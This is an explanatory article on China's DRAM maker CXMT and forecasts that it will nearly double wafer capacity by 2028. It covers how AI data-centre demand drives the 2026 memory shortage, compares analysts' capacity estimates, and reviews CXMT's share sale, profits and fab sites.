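# CXMT's plan to nearly double its DRAM output by 2028, and why consumers may see little relief

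## DRAM, CXMT and the memory shortage of 2026

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. It is based in Hefei, in the eastern province of Anhui, and ranks fourth in the world by DRAM revenue, behind Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. In October 2026, during a severe memory shortage, press reports citing the research firms Counterpoint Research and TrendForce put CXMT's capacity at about 320,000 silicon wafers a month and forecast nearly twice that by 2028. The reports also said that consumers buying PCs and phones should expect little relief. Whether that prediction makes sense depends on how a wafer becomes memory and how AI data centres came to compete with laptops for the same chips.

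### From wafer to memory

A computer keeps open programs and files in DRAM because its processor can reach them there almost instantly. DRAM stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor represents a one when charged and a zero when not. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its cells, and it loses its contents when the power goes off.

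Standard DRAM comes in two families. DDR chips, currently DDR5, go into desktop PCs and servers. LPDDR chips, currently LPDDR5, use less power and go into phones, tablets and thin laptops. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of cell, but its maker stacks eight, twelve or more DRAM chips and links them with thousands of vertical connections. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, and the connection between them is so wide that the processor can read far more data each second, even though the cells are no faster than those in a laptop.

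All of this memory is made in chip factories, called fabs, on wafers, which are polished discs of silicon 300 mm across. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away part of the film and repeat, through hundreds of steps. Most lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints finer features, and export controls keep those machines out of China. After the last step, the maker tests the chips, saws the wafer apart and packages the chips that work.

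The usual measure of a fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can start each month. What customers receive is bits, and the two are related like this:

bit output = wafers × bits per wafer × yield

Bits per wafer depend mostly on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, because newer nodes make smaller cells and fit more of them on each wafer. Yield is the share of chips that work. A hypothetical fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, with 1,500 16-gigabit chips on each, would produce 1.92 billion gigabits a month at 80% yield. At 90% yield, the same number of wafers would give 12.5% more memory. A node that fits 2,000 of these chips on a wafer would give a third more than the original node at the same yield. A forecast in wafers therefore leaves out both bits per wafer and yield, so two companies with equal wafer counts can ship very different amounts of memory.

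### How AI demand makes ordinary memory scarce

A fab takes years to build, so from one quarter to the next DRAM makers divide a nearly fixed number of wafers among HBM, servers, PCs and phones.

In June 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, said that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the multiple grows with each generation, according to a research note by S&P Global (2026). This is partly because an HBM chip needs room for the vertical connections and the circuits that drive them. Stacking also lowers yield, because one bad layer can spoil a stack. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of the stacks work.

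If memory makers switch 10 of every 100 wafers from standard DRAM to HBM, standard DRAM loses 10 wafers' worth of bits and HBM gains at most a third of that. Total memory output falls by nearly 7%, even with every fab running at full capacity.

The scarcity of 2026 also stems from data centres' enormous demand for standard DRAM. An AI server pairs accelerator chips (GPUs) with general-purpose processors (CPUs), and the CPUs use DDR5 or LPDDR5. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by operating other software, rely heavily on the CPUs. According to Counterpoint figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), AI data centres are moving from four GPUs per CPU to two, and perhaps towards one. Each CPU also comes with more memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, a CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much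 as in the previous generation.

Cloud companies have also gone back to buying plain servers. According to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), orders spread from HBM and the largest server modules to server modules of many sizes as AI companies shifted from training models to running them for customers. *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that TrendForce analyst Wang Yuqi estimated in July 2026 that servers made up 60% to 65% of the DRAM market and expected their share to reach 70% by 2027.

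Memory makers can use the same production lines for servers or for PCs and phones, and they have been favoring whichever is more profitable. In its price tracker for January 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that supplies of LPDDR4, the older phone memory, were drying up as Samsung, SK Hynix and even CXMT turned to DDR5 for servers. More wafers at CXMT will therefore not necessarily mean more memory for cheap phones, even if buyers hope a Chinese newcomer will supply that end of the market.

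Standard DRAM now appears to be more profitable than HBM, contrary to the popular account. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, said in late October that DRAM had climbed to about $2 per gigabit and that HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, was heading towards $4, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If HBM sells for twice as much per bit but takes three times the wafer area, as Bhatia's ratio implies, a wafer of HBM brings in about two-thirds as much as a wafer of standard DRAM, before counting the cost of stacking. This is a rough estimate from two round numbers, but Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) also find that standard DRAM now earns the higher margin in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

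The makers keep producing HBM partly because they sold it in advance. Micron had allocated its whole 2026 HBM supply by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global's note. If a maker did move wafers back to DDR5, data centres would be better customers for the extra memory than laptop buyers, because server memory sells for more per gigabyte than consumer memory, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The way memory is sold makes the shortage worse for smaller customers. Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the maker for a set period, while everyone else pays something closer to the spot price, the going rate for immediate delivery. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that large buyers increasingly sign long-term supply agreements, which leave them less dependent on the spot market. Price ceilings under such agreements apply to about half of all purchases, according to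 TrendForce figures in a Korean news report, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). North American cloud companies ordered additional server modules just after negotiating theirs. PC and phone makers without such agreements have to compete for the remaining supply.

The bidding has also raised contract prices. TechRadar reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. It also puts the fall in phone and PC shipments at about 20%.

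### The third quarter of 2026 in figures

Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue for July to September 2026 at close to $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Bit shipments rose by only about 4%, and the average price, including HBM, reached $1.9 per gigabit. At that price, the 16 gigabytes of memory in a mid-range laptop would cost about $240.

The 369% rise in revenue and the 4% rise in shipments cover different periods, which is easy to miss because most press coverage prints them side by side. Revenue is compared with the third quarter of 2025. Shipments are compared with the second quarter of 2026, according to a news flash on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). The quarterly reading also fits better with Counterpoint's projection at the start of the year that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026. Growth of 4% a quarter compounds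 to about 17% a year, which is much closer to that projection than 4% for the whole year would be.

This somewhat changes the split between price and volume. If shipments had grown only 4% in the year, the average price would have had to rise to about four and a half times its earlier level to produce that revenue. With 17% to 24% more bits, it would have had to rise to roughly four times that level. Counterpoint's main point, that price accounts for nearly all the growth, holds either way.

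TrendForce's separate estimate of third-quarter revenue is nearly the same, at $192.6 billion. That is up 24.5% from the $154.7 billion that Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported for the second quarter. Together with Counterpoint's 4% growth in volume, this implies that the average price rose by about a fifth in three months. Revenue grew more slowly than in the second quarter, when it rose 59.5% while the makers' stocks of unsold chips were at historic lows.

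Revenue grew fastest in ordinary memory. DDR revenue rose 500% in a year and LPDDR revenue almost 400%, while HBM revenue nearly doubled, so HBM's share of the market shrank.

Le Monde Informatique reports Counterpoint's revenue shares for the third quarter. The earlier columns below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Maker | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
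|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 10% | 9% |

TrendForce's shares for the three largest makers are all within half a point of these. Together the three hold nearly 90% of the market.

Counterpoint puts CXMT's share of the DRAM market at 10% for the second quarter, but it first published 7%, the figure reported in TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground* (2026). The revision turns CXMT's third-quarter gain in share into a loss. CXMT's own revenue provides a fairly good check on the new figure. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, gives it as 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter and 269 billion yuan for the first nine months. Subtracting the third quarter, and the $7.3 billion that Wang and colleagues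 report for the first, leaves about $15 billion for the second. That is close to a tenth of TrendForce's total for the quarter, so the revised figure looks right and CXMT's share did slip a little in the summer. SK Hynix increased its DRAM revenue by more than 40% in the third quarter, thanks to steep price rises for American cloud companies. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share could come under more pressure from the fourth quarter, as its rivals ship HBM4.

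CXMT's share still nearly doubled over the full year, in large part because prices rose. DDR and LPDDR brought in 98% of its 2025 revenue, according to the prospectus figures in Yicai's report, and prices rose fastest for those products. A company with that mix gains revenue share in such a market even if its share of the bits doesn't change. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, at prices about 57% higher, according to Wang and colleagues.

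### Where CXMT came from

Zhu Yiming started CXMT with the city government of Hefei in 2016, under the project name "506". He had trained as a physicist, worked in Silicon Valley and founded the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice. DRAM was a hard business to enter because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated it and had built up four decades of patents, and a newcomer had to pay for a fab before it could sell any chips. Hefei's state investment funds put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. According to Wang and colleagues, the city also drew suppliers to the area, including two packaging and testing firms next door to the plant, and its funds stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses. Even after its first annual profit, in 2025, CXMT had an accumulated deficit of about 36.7 billion yuan. State investors still held more than 30% of the company when it prepared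 to list in Shanghai in 2026.

CXMT's early technology came from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. Polaris Innovations, a Canadian-owned patent firm, bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications in 2015 and licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. The most valuable item was a cell design called the buried wordline, which puts the wire that switches a row of cells in a trench in the silicon. This cuts the area of a cell by a quarter and reduces leakage, and the three largest DRAM makers use the same basic architecture today. Documents alone were not enough to run a production line, so CXMT also hired people, including Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a senior Qimonda engineer who had worked on the stacked capacitors that CXMT's chips rely on. It also recruited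 heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to the company. CXMT has since become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with revenue rising from about $1.2 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025.

CXMT already makes more wafers than its revenue would suggest. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, though Micron's share of the world's DRAM revenue is more than twice as large. The revenue gap comes partly from what each company sells and partly from how much memory each gets out of a wafer. In the same analysis, CXMT had 9% of the world's bit shipments in 2025 and 13% of the world's wafer capacity (11% in another passage), which would mean that its average wafer yielded roughly 70% to 80% as much memory as the industry average.

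## What the analysts forecast, and how the figures differ

Most readers saw the October 2026 forecast in TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*, dated 19 October. TechRadar took it from the hardware news site Wccftech, which had found it in an X post by P Equity Research that cited Counterpoint and TrendForce. In August, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) had also cited P Equity Research for a forecast that came from someone else.

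The October series rises from about 320,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 420,000 in 2027 and nearly double the 2026 figure by 2028. Doubling would give 640,000, so "nearly double" should mean roughly 600,000. TechRadar attributes the figures to the two research firms jointly, without specifying which firm supplied which. It also reports that CXMT could double its "memory production", which is not the same as doubling the number of wafers, because bits per wafer and yield can also change.

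### Counterpoint's slower schedule

The first two numbers are almost certainly Counterpoint's. On 15 July, as CXMT prepared to sell shares in Shanghai, Counterpoint Research (2026) wrote that the company would expand from 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 by 2027. Counterpoint also reported CXMT's own aims of doubling capacity by 2030 and tripling it by 2035, which would mean 640,000 and 960,000 wafers a month if counted from 320,000.

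This schedule is slower than nearly doubling by 2028. Steady growth from 420,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 640,000 at the end of 2030 would put CXMT at about 490,000 at the end of 2028, roughly 50% more than in 2026. To reach 600,000 by then, CXMT would have to add 180,000 in 2028, after adding 100,000 in 2027. Counterpoint forecasts that CXMT's share of the world's memory bits will rise only from 9% to 11% by 2028, which also fits the slower schedule better.

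Nothing in Counterpoint's July text explains a faster schedule. Some of the gap could come from how "by 2030" is read. If it means the start of 2030, the same straight line reaches 530,000 at the end of 2028, which is closer but still well short. Counterpoint may also have raised its forecast between July and October, since CXMT had by then received the money from its share sale. The 2028 number may instead come from TrendForce.

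If the figure does come from TrendForce, it may not be a TrendForce forecast. In early August, TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that put CXMT at about 300,000 wafers a month, rising to more than 600,000 with its new fabs. The article came from TrendForce's news desk, which works independently of its research team. Someone writing a short post on X could easily have credited the Reuters number to TrendForce. This is a guess, but the number fits, and Counterpoint's schedule does not come near 600,000 before 2030.

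It also matters whether these totals include wafers for HBM. Counterpoint's 320,000 is CXMT's whole monthly capacity, so it should include them. This makes little difference for 2026, because CXMT was aiming to start mass-producing HBM only at the end of the year, but it could matter much more by 2028. Zuhair, a reporter at Wccftech, described a plan to move a large part of CXMT's DRAM production to HBM3, an older generation of HBM that Chinese AI chips could use. *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), from the technology blog Borecraft, puts the shift at about 60,000 wafers a month, or 20% of output.

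If CXMT made 600,000 wafers a month in 2028 and still gave 20% of them to HBM, 480,000 would be left for standard DRAM. That would be 50% more than in 2026, even though CXMT's total output would have nearly doubled.

### The other estimates

CXMT's share sale prompted a burst of forecasts in the summer of 2026. The Japanese bank Nomura published one of the most detailed on 27 July, the day the shares began trading. *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung, Micron* (Liu, 2026) reports that Nomura put CXMT's capacity at 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 550,000 at the end of 2028. The 2028 forecast is 72% higher than Counterpoint's figure of 320,000. It is nearly double Nomura's figure for the end of 2025, but only 57% higher than its forecast for the end of 2026.

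Nomura's forecast supported a price target of 116 yuan a share, when the shares had closed at 49 yuan. *CXMT Deep Dive*, a 404kresearch newsletter analysis of Nomura's work, describes what would happen if sanctions delayed two phases of the Shanghai project. Without those phases, which amount to 200,000 wafers a month, Nomura would expect 30% less revenue in 2028. Nomura's monthly wafer figure also rises by 200,000 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, so nearly all the growth it expects after 2026 appears to depend on one site.

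Citrini Research, an investment research firm, is more bullish. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports that Citrini expected CXMT to have capacity for 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 950,000 in 2030. Citrini published no figures for the years between. CXMT would reach about 580,000 in 2028 if it grew by the same percentage each year, or 650,000 if it added the same capacity each year. The October forecast falls inside that range. Citrini concedes that China is much harder to forecast than the established makers, mainly because of uncertainty over lithography machines. Tom's Hardware thinks Citrini is too optimistic about how soon Chinese-built machines will arrive.

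A much larger figure that circulated in July also comes from Citrini's work. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026), CXMT had grown eighteenfold in a few years. The 40,000 is monthly output from 2020, but the article makes clear that the 720,000 is output for a whole quarter at the end of 2025. That is 240,000 wafers a month, or six times the 2020 figure. Because 720,000 also happens to be Citrini's estimate of Samsung's monthly capacity in 2026, a reader who saw both numbers could wrongly conclude that CXMT had already caught up with the largest memory maker in the world.

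TechSpot also gives Citrini's forecast for the end of 2026 as a range of 350,000 to 375,000. The upper end may be a mistake, since 375,000 is Citrini's figure for Micron.

Shilov traces the 300,000 in the Reuters estimate to unofficial reports that each of CXMT's existing fabs can process about 100,000 wafers a month. The higher figure, more than 600,000, is what CXMT could make once its new fabs are full, and Reuters gave no year for it. TweakTown's *CXMT is considering a second Beijing DRAM fab* counts the proposed Beijing fab towards that total, but TrendForce's summary of the Reuters report describes the talks on that fab as at an early stage. Part of the 600,000 may therefore depend on a fab that CXMT has not yet decided to build.

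In *Cheaper RAM is coming, at least outside America*, Evans (2026), who writes a blog about Apple, repeats an industry estimate from the Korean outlet Digital Today that CXMT will go from 300,000 wafers a month to 600,000 by the fourth quarter of 2028. This is the closest match to the October forecast, but Evans doesn't name the analysts behind the estimate.

| Forecaster | Reported by | Date (2026) | Near-term wafers a month | Later wafers a month | Method and what it counts |
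|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Counterpoint Research | 15 July | 320,000 now, 420,000 by 2027 | About 640,000 by 2030, 960,000 by 2035 | Study of CXMT's sites; later figures are CXMT's aims |
| Citrini | Tom's Hardware | July | 350,000 at end of 2026 | 950,000 in 2030 | Bottom-up model of wafer starts |
| Nomura | Liu | 27 July | 350,000 at end of 2026 | 550,000 at end of 2028 | Bank's estimate of year-end capacity |
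| Reuters | TrendForce | 4 August | About 300,000 now | Over 600,000, no year | Unofficial figures per fab; assumes new fabs are full |
| Unnamed industry analysts | Evans | 26 August | 300,000 now | 600,000 by Q4 2028 | Method not given; monthly capacity |
| Counterpoint and TrendForce, via P Equity Research | TechRadar | 19 October | 320,000 in 2026, 420,000 next year | Nearly double by 2028 | Two firms' forecasts combined |

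Three of the six rows show about 600,000, but all three could come from the same source, because the industry estimate has no named author and the October figure was relayed several times. Citrini and Nomura appear to have reached their numbers separately, so they are better evidence that CXMT's capacity will grow a lot by 2028. Nomura's total is 50,000 below the others.

Citrini also gives a figure of 600,000, but for all of China's own DRAM makers combined, once several smaller companies start up their fabs. CXMT accounts for 350,000 of that total.

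### How analysts make these forecasts

Analysts usually forecast capacity one fab at a time, then add up the results. For each fab, they start with the floor area of the cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines, because that area limits how many wafers the fab could ever process. Then they estimate how many machines the company has installed, how quickly it will add more and how long each new line will take to reach full speed. Citrini works this way, and Counterpoint apparently does too. Counterpoint's July figures draw on a paid study by Hwang and Bai (2026), *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 35*, which covers CXMT's fabs in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai and its difficulties in buying equipment.

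A finished fab building can stand without machines for a long time, as Citrini's figures for two smaller Chinese companies show. JHICC has cleanroom space for 120,000 wafers a month in Jinjiang, but it expected equipment for the first 60,000 only by the end of 2026. Swaysure has completed a fab in Shenzhen for 140,000 wafers a month. Citrini's table lists no capacity for either company in 2026, whereas an analyst who counted buildings would have listed 260,000 wafers a month.

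Analysts can check such a model against equipment orders. Suppose a lithography machine can expose 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. In a 30-day month it makes 144,000 exposures. If every wafer must pass through machines of this type 25 times, one machine supports about 5,800 wafers a month, and a maker that wants another 100,000 wafers a month needs 17 or 18 more machines. These numbers are illustrative, but an analyst with the real ones can tell whether a company has bought enough machines for the expansion it has announced. The method works less well when a company stockpiles equipment, because a machine that arrives in 2024 may not process its first wafer until 2027.

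Analysts also talk to people who sell to CXMT or buy from it. Gary Huang, head of the research firm Yole Group's Asian business, says in KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* that Yole's view of Chinese expansion comes from such supply-chain checks. A supplier of gases or machine parts often knows when a new production line will start well before the company announces it. But outsiders can't repeat these checks, and several research firms may be calling the same few suppliers. Matching figures from two firms may therefore be based on less independent evidence than they seem to be.

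### Why the figures diverge

Most of the disagreement over 2026 disappears when the forecasts are compared by date. Nomura puts CXMT at 280,000 wafers a month at the start of the year and 350,000 at the end. The midpoint is 315,000, close to the 320,000 Counterpoint gave in mid-July. Reuters gave a round 300,000 a few weeks later. *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026) gives the same 350,000 as Nomura and Citrini, and SemiAnalysis also expects that figure at the end of the year.

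Annual figures have the same problem. A company that grows steadily from 280,000 to 350,000 wafers a month over a year averages 315,000, and an analyst could report any of the three as its capacity "in 2026". The average and the year-end figure differ by 35,000 wafers a month, a third of the growth that Counterpoint expects by 2027.

Estimates of output are lower than estimates of capacity. Citrini's output figure for the last quarter of 2025 works out at 240,000 wafers a month, while Nomura puts year-end capacity at 280,000 and Borecraft at about 290,000. These figures are compatible because a fab that keeps installing machines through the autumn has more capacity on 31 December than it averaged over the quarter, and its newest lines spend their first months on test wafers. Some of the 40,000 to 50,000 difference could also be error in the estimates.

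The estimates for the end of 2028 differ by more than timing can explain. Counterpoint's schedule implies 490,000 to 530,000 wafers a month, Nomura forecasts 550,000, and Citrini forecasts 580,000 to 650,000. These totals include production lines that do not exist yet, so the analysts have to judge how many of CXMT's plans will be completed, and when. Citrini expects CXMT to complete projects in three cities, "assuming everything goes as planned", as Tom's Hardware puts it. In Nomura's sanctions scenario, losing a single project cuts the 2028 total by more than a third.

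According to TechNews' *中國記憶體擴產推進，業者看有效產能釋出仍需時間* (2026), people in the memory industry expected a delay, when CXMT listed its shares, before its planned capacity became effective capacity, meaning lines that turn out good chips in volume. They wanted to see how construction, yields and demand developed before judging how much CXMT would change the market. Even if a wafer forecast is right, buyers could therefore get less memory in 2028 than it implies.

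### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some analysts' forecasts of CXMT's growth are now old enough to check. In the spring of 2025, Fan and Li collected several in *China's CXMT muscles into DRAM's top tier*. The research firm Omdia expected CXMT to produce 2.73 million wafers in 2025, 68% more than the 1.62 million of 2024. Earlier forecasts had put the growth at only 20%, or about 1.94 million wafers.

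CXMT was making about 200,000 wafers a month in the first quarter of 2025, according to Fan and Li, and Citrini's figure for the end of the year is 240,000. If output rose evenly in between, the year's total was about 2.64 million, which would make Omdia's forecast only 3% too high and the older forecasts more than a quarter too low. But Omdia had the advantage of forecasting after most of the 68% increase had happened, since 200,000 wafers a month already put CXMT on course for 2.4 million that year.

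The prediction in the same article that CXMT would reach 300,000 wafers a month by 2026 is a harder test, because it required adding another 100,000 wafers a month within a year or so. It was about right. Nomura and Borecraft estimate CXMT's output at 280,000 to 290,000 as 2026 began, and Counterpoint estimates 320,000 by July. This agreement is limited support for the forecast, because the 2026 figures are also analysts' estimates. If everyone in the industry has been overcounting CXMT's machines in the same way, the forecasts and the results would still agree.

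An older projection was also fairly accurate. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that CXMT was expected to go from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 by 2024. Based on Fan and Li's annual total, CXMT averaged about 135,000 a month in 2024. It reached 200,000 in the first quarter of 2025. The forecasters were a few months to a year early, depending on which part of 2024 they meant.

Forecasts of CXMT's market share have been much less accurate. Notebookcheck also quoted Gou Jiazhang, general manager of the chip designer Silicon Motion, as saying that CXMT could take about 15% of the world DRAM market by late 2025. TrendForce projected 12% by the end of that year, according to Fan and Li's article. CXMT fell well short of both, with 5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 9% of the bits shipped over the year. TweakTown reports a share of 8% for the first quarter of 2026.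 Only CXMT's share of the world's wafer capacity was near 12%.

Analysts have been better at predicting how many wafers CXMT would process than what market share it would gain. This is unsurprising, because market share depends on much besides wafers, including what Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron do. Their record is a reason to trust the October forecast more on wafers than on market share.

Even wafer forecasts have been less accurate when analysts looked further ahead. *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans*, a post on an investors' forum, reports that in August 2024 TrendForce expected CXMT's wafer output in 2025 to come within 10% of Micron's. Citrini now expects that to happen at the end of 2026, when it forecasts 350,000 wafers a month for CXMT and 375,000 for Micron. TrendForce was right about the direction but about a year too early. The same error in the October forecast would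 move the near-doubling from 2028 to 2029, a year before CXMT's own target of 2030.

CXMT's monthly capacity grew from about 100,000 wafers in early 2024 to 280,000 at the end of 2025, an increase of roughly 90,000 a year. Nomura's forecast for 2027 and 2028 requires 100,000 a year, only slightly more. To reach 600,000 by the fourth quarter of 2028, CXMT would have to add about 130,000 a year from the summer of 2026, and Citrini's path to 2030 requires 150,000 a year. On Counterpoint's schedule, CXMT could slow to a little over 70,000 a year after 2027 and still double its capacity by 2030.

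## What company filings and construction sites show

CXMT can almost certainly afford to double its capacity. Its accounts are good evidence of its funds and commitments, but not of how many wafers a fab will process in 2028. The best guide to that is how far along each site is and how long a fab normally takes to reach full output.

### The share sale

CXMT sought 29.5 billion yuan from its Shanghai share sale and raised more than twice that. The offer notice in the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) set the price at 8.66 yuan a share, which brought in 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). CXMT also used its option to sell extra shares. After costs, it kept 66.3 billion yuan, 36.8 billion more than its target, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) ranks the sale as mainland China's second-largest initial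 public offering, after Agricultural Bank of China's in 2010.

CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July, according to its listing announcement and its auditor, Deloitte China (2026). Some accounts date the listing to 16 July, which was the deadline for investors to apply for shares.

CXMT's stated plans for this money do not include the new fabs. The original 29.5 billion yuan was for research and for upgrading production lines, which can increase output without adding fabs, KrASIA reported. In September CXMT assigned 18 billion yuan of the excess to two further projects in Hefei, with 13 billion for a research base for new memory wafers and 5 billion for a plant for testing wafers and assembling memory modules. That left nearly 19 billion yuan without a stated use, so some of it could still go into fabs.

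The testing plant could also affect the 2028 forecast. CXMT expects that it may run short of testing capacity as it processes more wafers, and that outside firms may not have enough to spare. But the plant will take 37 months to build, so it would be finished in autumn 2029 if work began at once. If CXMT nearly doubles its wafer output by 2028, it will have to find the extra testing capacity elsewhere for most of a year. The research base will take 30 months, until about spring 2029.

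### Revenue, profit and the cost of expanding

CXMT's profits now matter far more than its initial share sale. It earned about 54 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone (陳, 2026, *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*), almost as much as the sale raised.

| 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 50.8 | 24.8 | – |
| Second quarter | About 99.5 | About 52.8 | 87% |
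| Third quarter | 118.7 | About 54 | 89.5% |

The first-quarter figures come from 王 (2026), *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*. Second-quarter revenue and profit are calculated by subtracting the other quarters from CXMT's cumulative totals. One of those totals is the first-half profit of 77.6 billion yuan, from TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). The third-quarter revenue and margin are from CXMT's 30 October filing, as reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. 长鑫科技's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026) states on its first pages that the half-year accounts are unaudited.

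CXMT made a first-half profit of 77.6 billion yuan, well above the 50 to 57 billion it had forecast in May. In all of 2025 it had earned less than 2 billion.

CXMT's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 89.5% in the third quarter. That puts the cost at about 12.4 billion yuan, slightly less than the second quarter's roughly 12.9 billion. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Cao Kanyu, CXMT's chief executive, told investors on 17 November that higher capacity and faster ramp-up at the fabs had helped to raise revenue, along with higher prices. But revenue rose by 19%, and the average price across the DRAM market rose by about a fifth in the same three months. If CXMT's prices rose at the market's pace, it can't have sold much more memory than in the second quarter. The results show that CXMT is very profitable,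 but they are weak evidence that its output is growing quickly.

CXMT's accounts also suggest that each additional 100,000 wafers a month of capacity costs roughly 77 billion yuan ($11 billion). According to the listing announcement, the book value of its buildings, machines and other fixed assets rose from 84.5 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 183 billion at the end of 2025. That is after 39.6 billion yuan of depreciation, so CXMT must have brought about 138 billion yuan of new assets into use. Its capacity grew by about 180,000 wafers a month over roughly the same period.

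The estimate is probably a little high, because some of the money went into upgrading older lines. Still, it agrees well with the Reuters figure of more than $10 billion for a leading-edge DRAM fab, which TrendForce relayed.

At that cost, going from 320,000 wafers a month to 600,000 would take about 215 billion yuan. CXMT would earn that in four quarters like the last one. It doesn't seem to be hoarding cash. In October its chairman, Zhu Yiming, proposed spending 1 to 2 billion yuan to buy back shares, according to 곽 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입*.

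CXMT also has help paying for its fabs. It directly owns only about 31% of one and 32% of the other of two important subsidiaries, Changxin Xinqiao in Hefei and Changxin Jidian in Beijing. It controls them through voting agreements with some of the other owners, which include local state investors. The national chip investment fund alone put about 14.56 billion yuan into Changxin Xinqiao, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Memory Maker Gets $2 Billion Govt Fund Infusion*.

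Much of these subsidiaries' profit does not go to CXMT's shareholders. This may partly explain why net profit rose only about 2% in the third quarter while revenue rose 19%. Higher taxes or research spending could also have contributed.

The main financial risk is that prices fall before the fabs are finished. Between 2015 and 2025, DRAM prices ranged from $1.78 to $7.89 a gigabyte, according to the listing announcement. Counterpoint's average of $1.9 per gigabit for the third quarter of 2026 is about $15 a gigabyte, nearly twice the 2015–2025 peak. CXMT warned investors that the growth of early 2026 may not last. In 2023, the year of the lowest price, it lost 16.3 billion yuan. A new fab needs machines for several years after construction starts, so prices in 2027 and 2028 will also affect how much CXMT can spend.

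But CXMT has expanded through a slump before, because Hefei's state funds kept funding it. Li Ziyan (2026), in a study for the credit rating agency Dagong, attributes this partly to the city's strong finances and to rules that allowed its fund managers to take losses. Li doubts that other cities can simply copy the arrangement. That matters because CXMT is now expanding in Shanghai and Beijing, although the company needs outside money much less than it did in 2023.

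### The sites

| Site | Status | Planned wafers a month | Start of production | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei, two fabs | Running | About 100,000 each | Already producing | CXMT, Hefei and national state funds |
| Beijing, first fab | Running | About 100,000 | Already producing | CXMT and funds linked to the local development zone |
| Shanghai | Being built and equipped | Two to three times Hefei's capacity | 2027 | City support, amount undisclosed |
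| Hefei, new fab | Under construction | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Beijing, second fab | Early talks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | CXMT is seeking money from the development zone |

The unofficial figure of 100,000 wafers per fab that Shilov cites is probably too low. Several analysts expect CXMT to produce 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. KrASIA's sources expected Shanghai to start production only in 2027, so unless the new Hefei fab opens very soon, the three older fabs would have to supply the full amount, or about 117,000 each. Either these fabs have room for more machines than the unofficial figure suggests, or the analysts are too optimistic.

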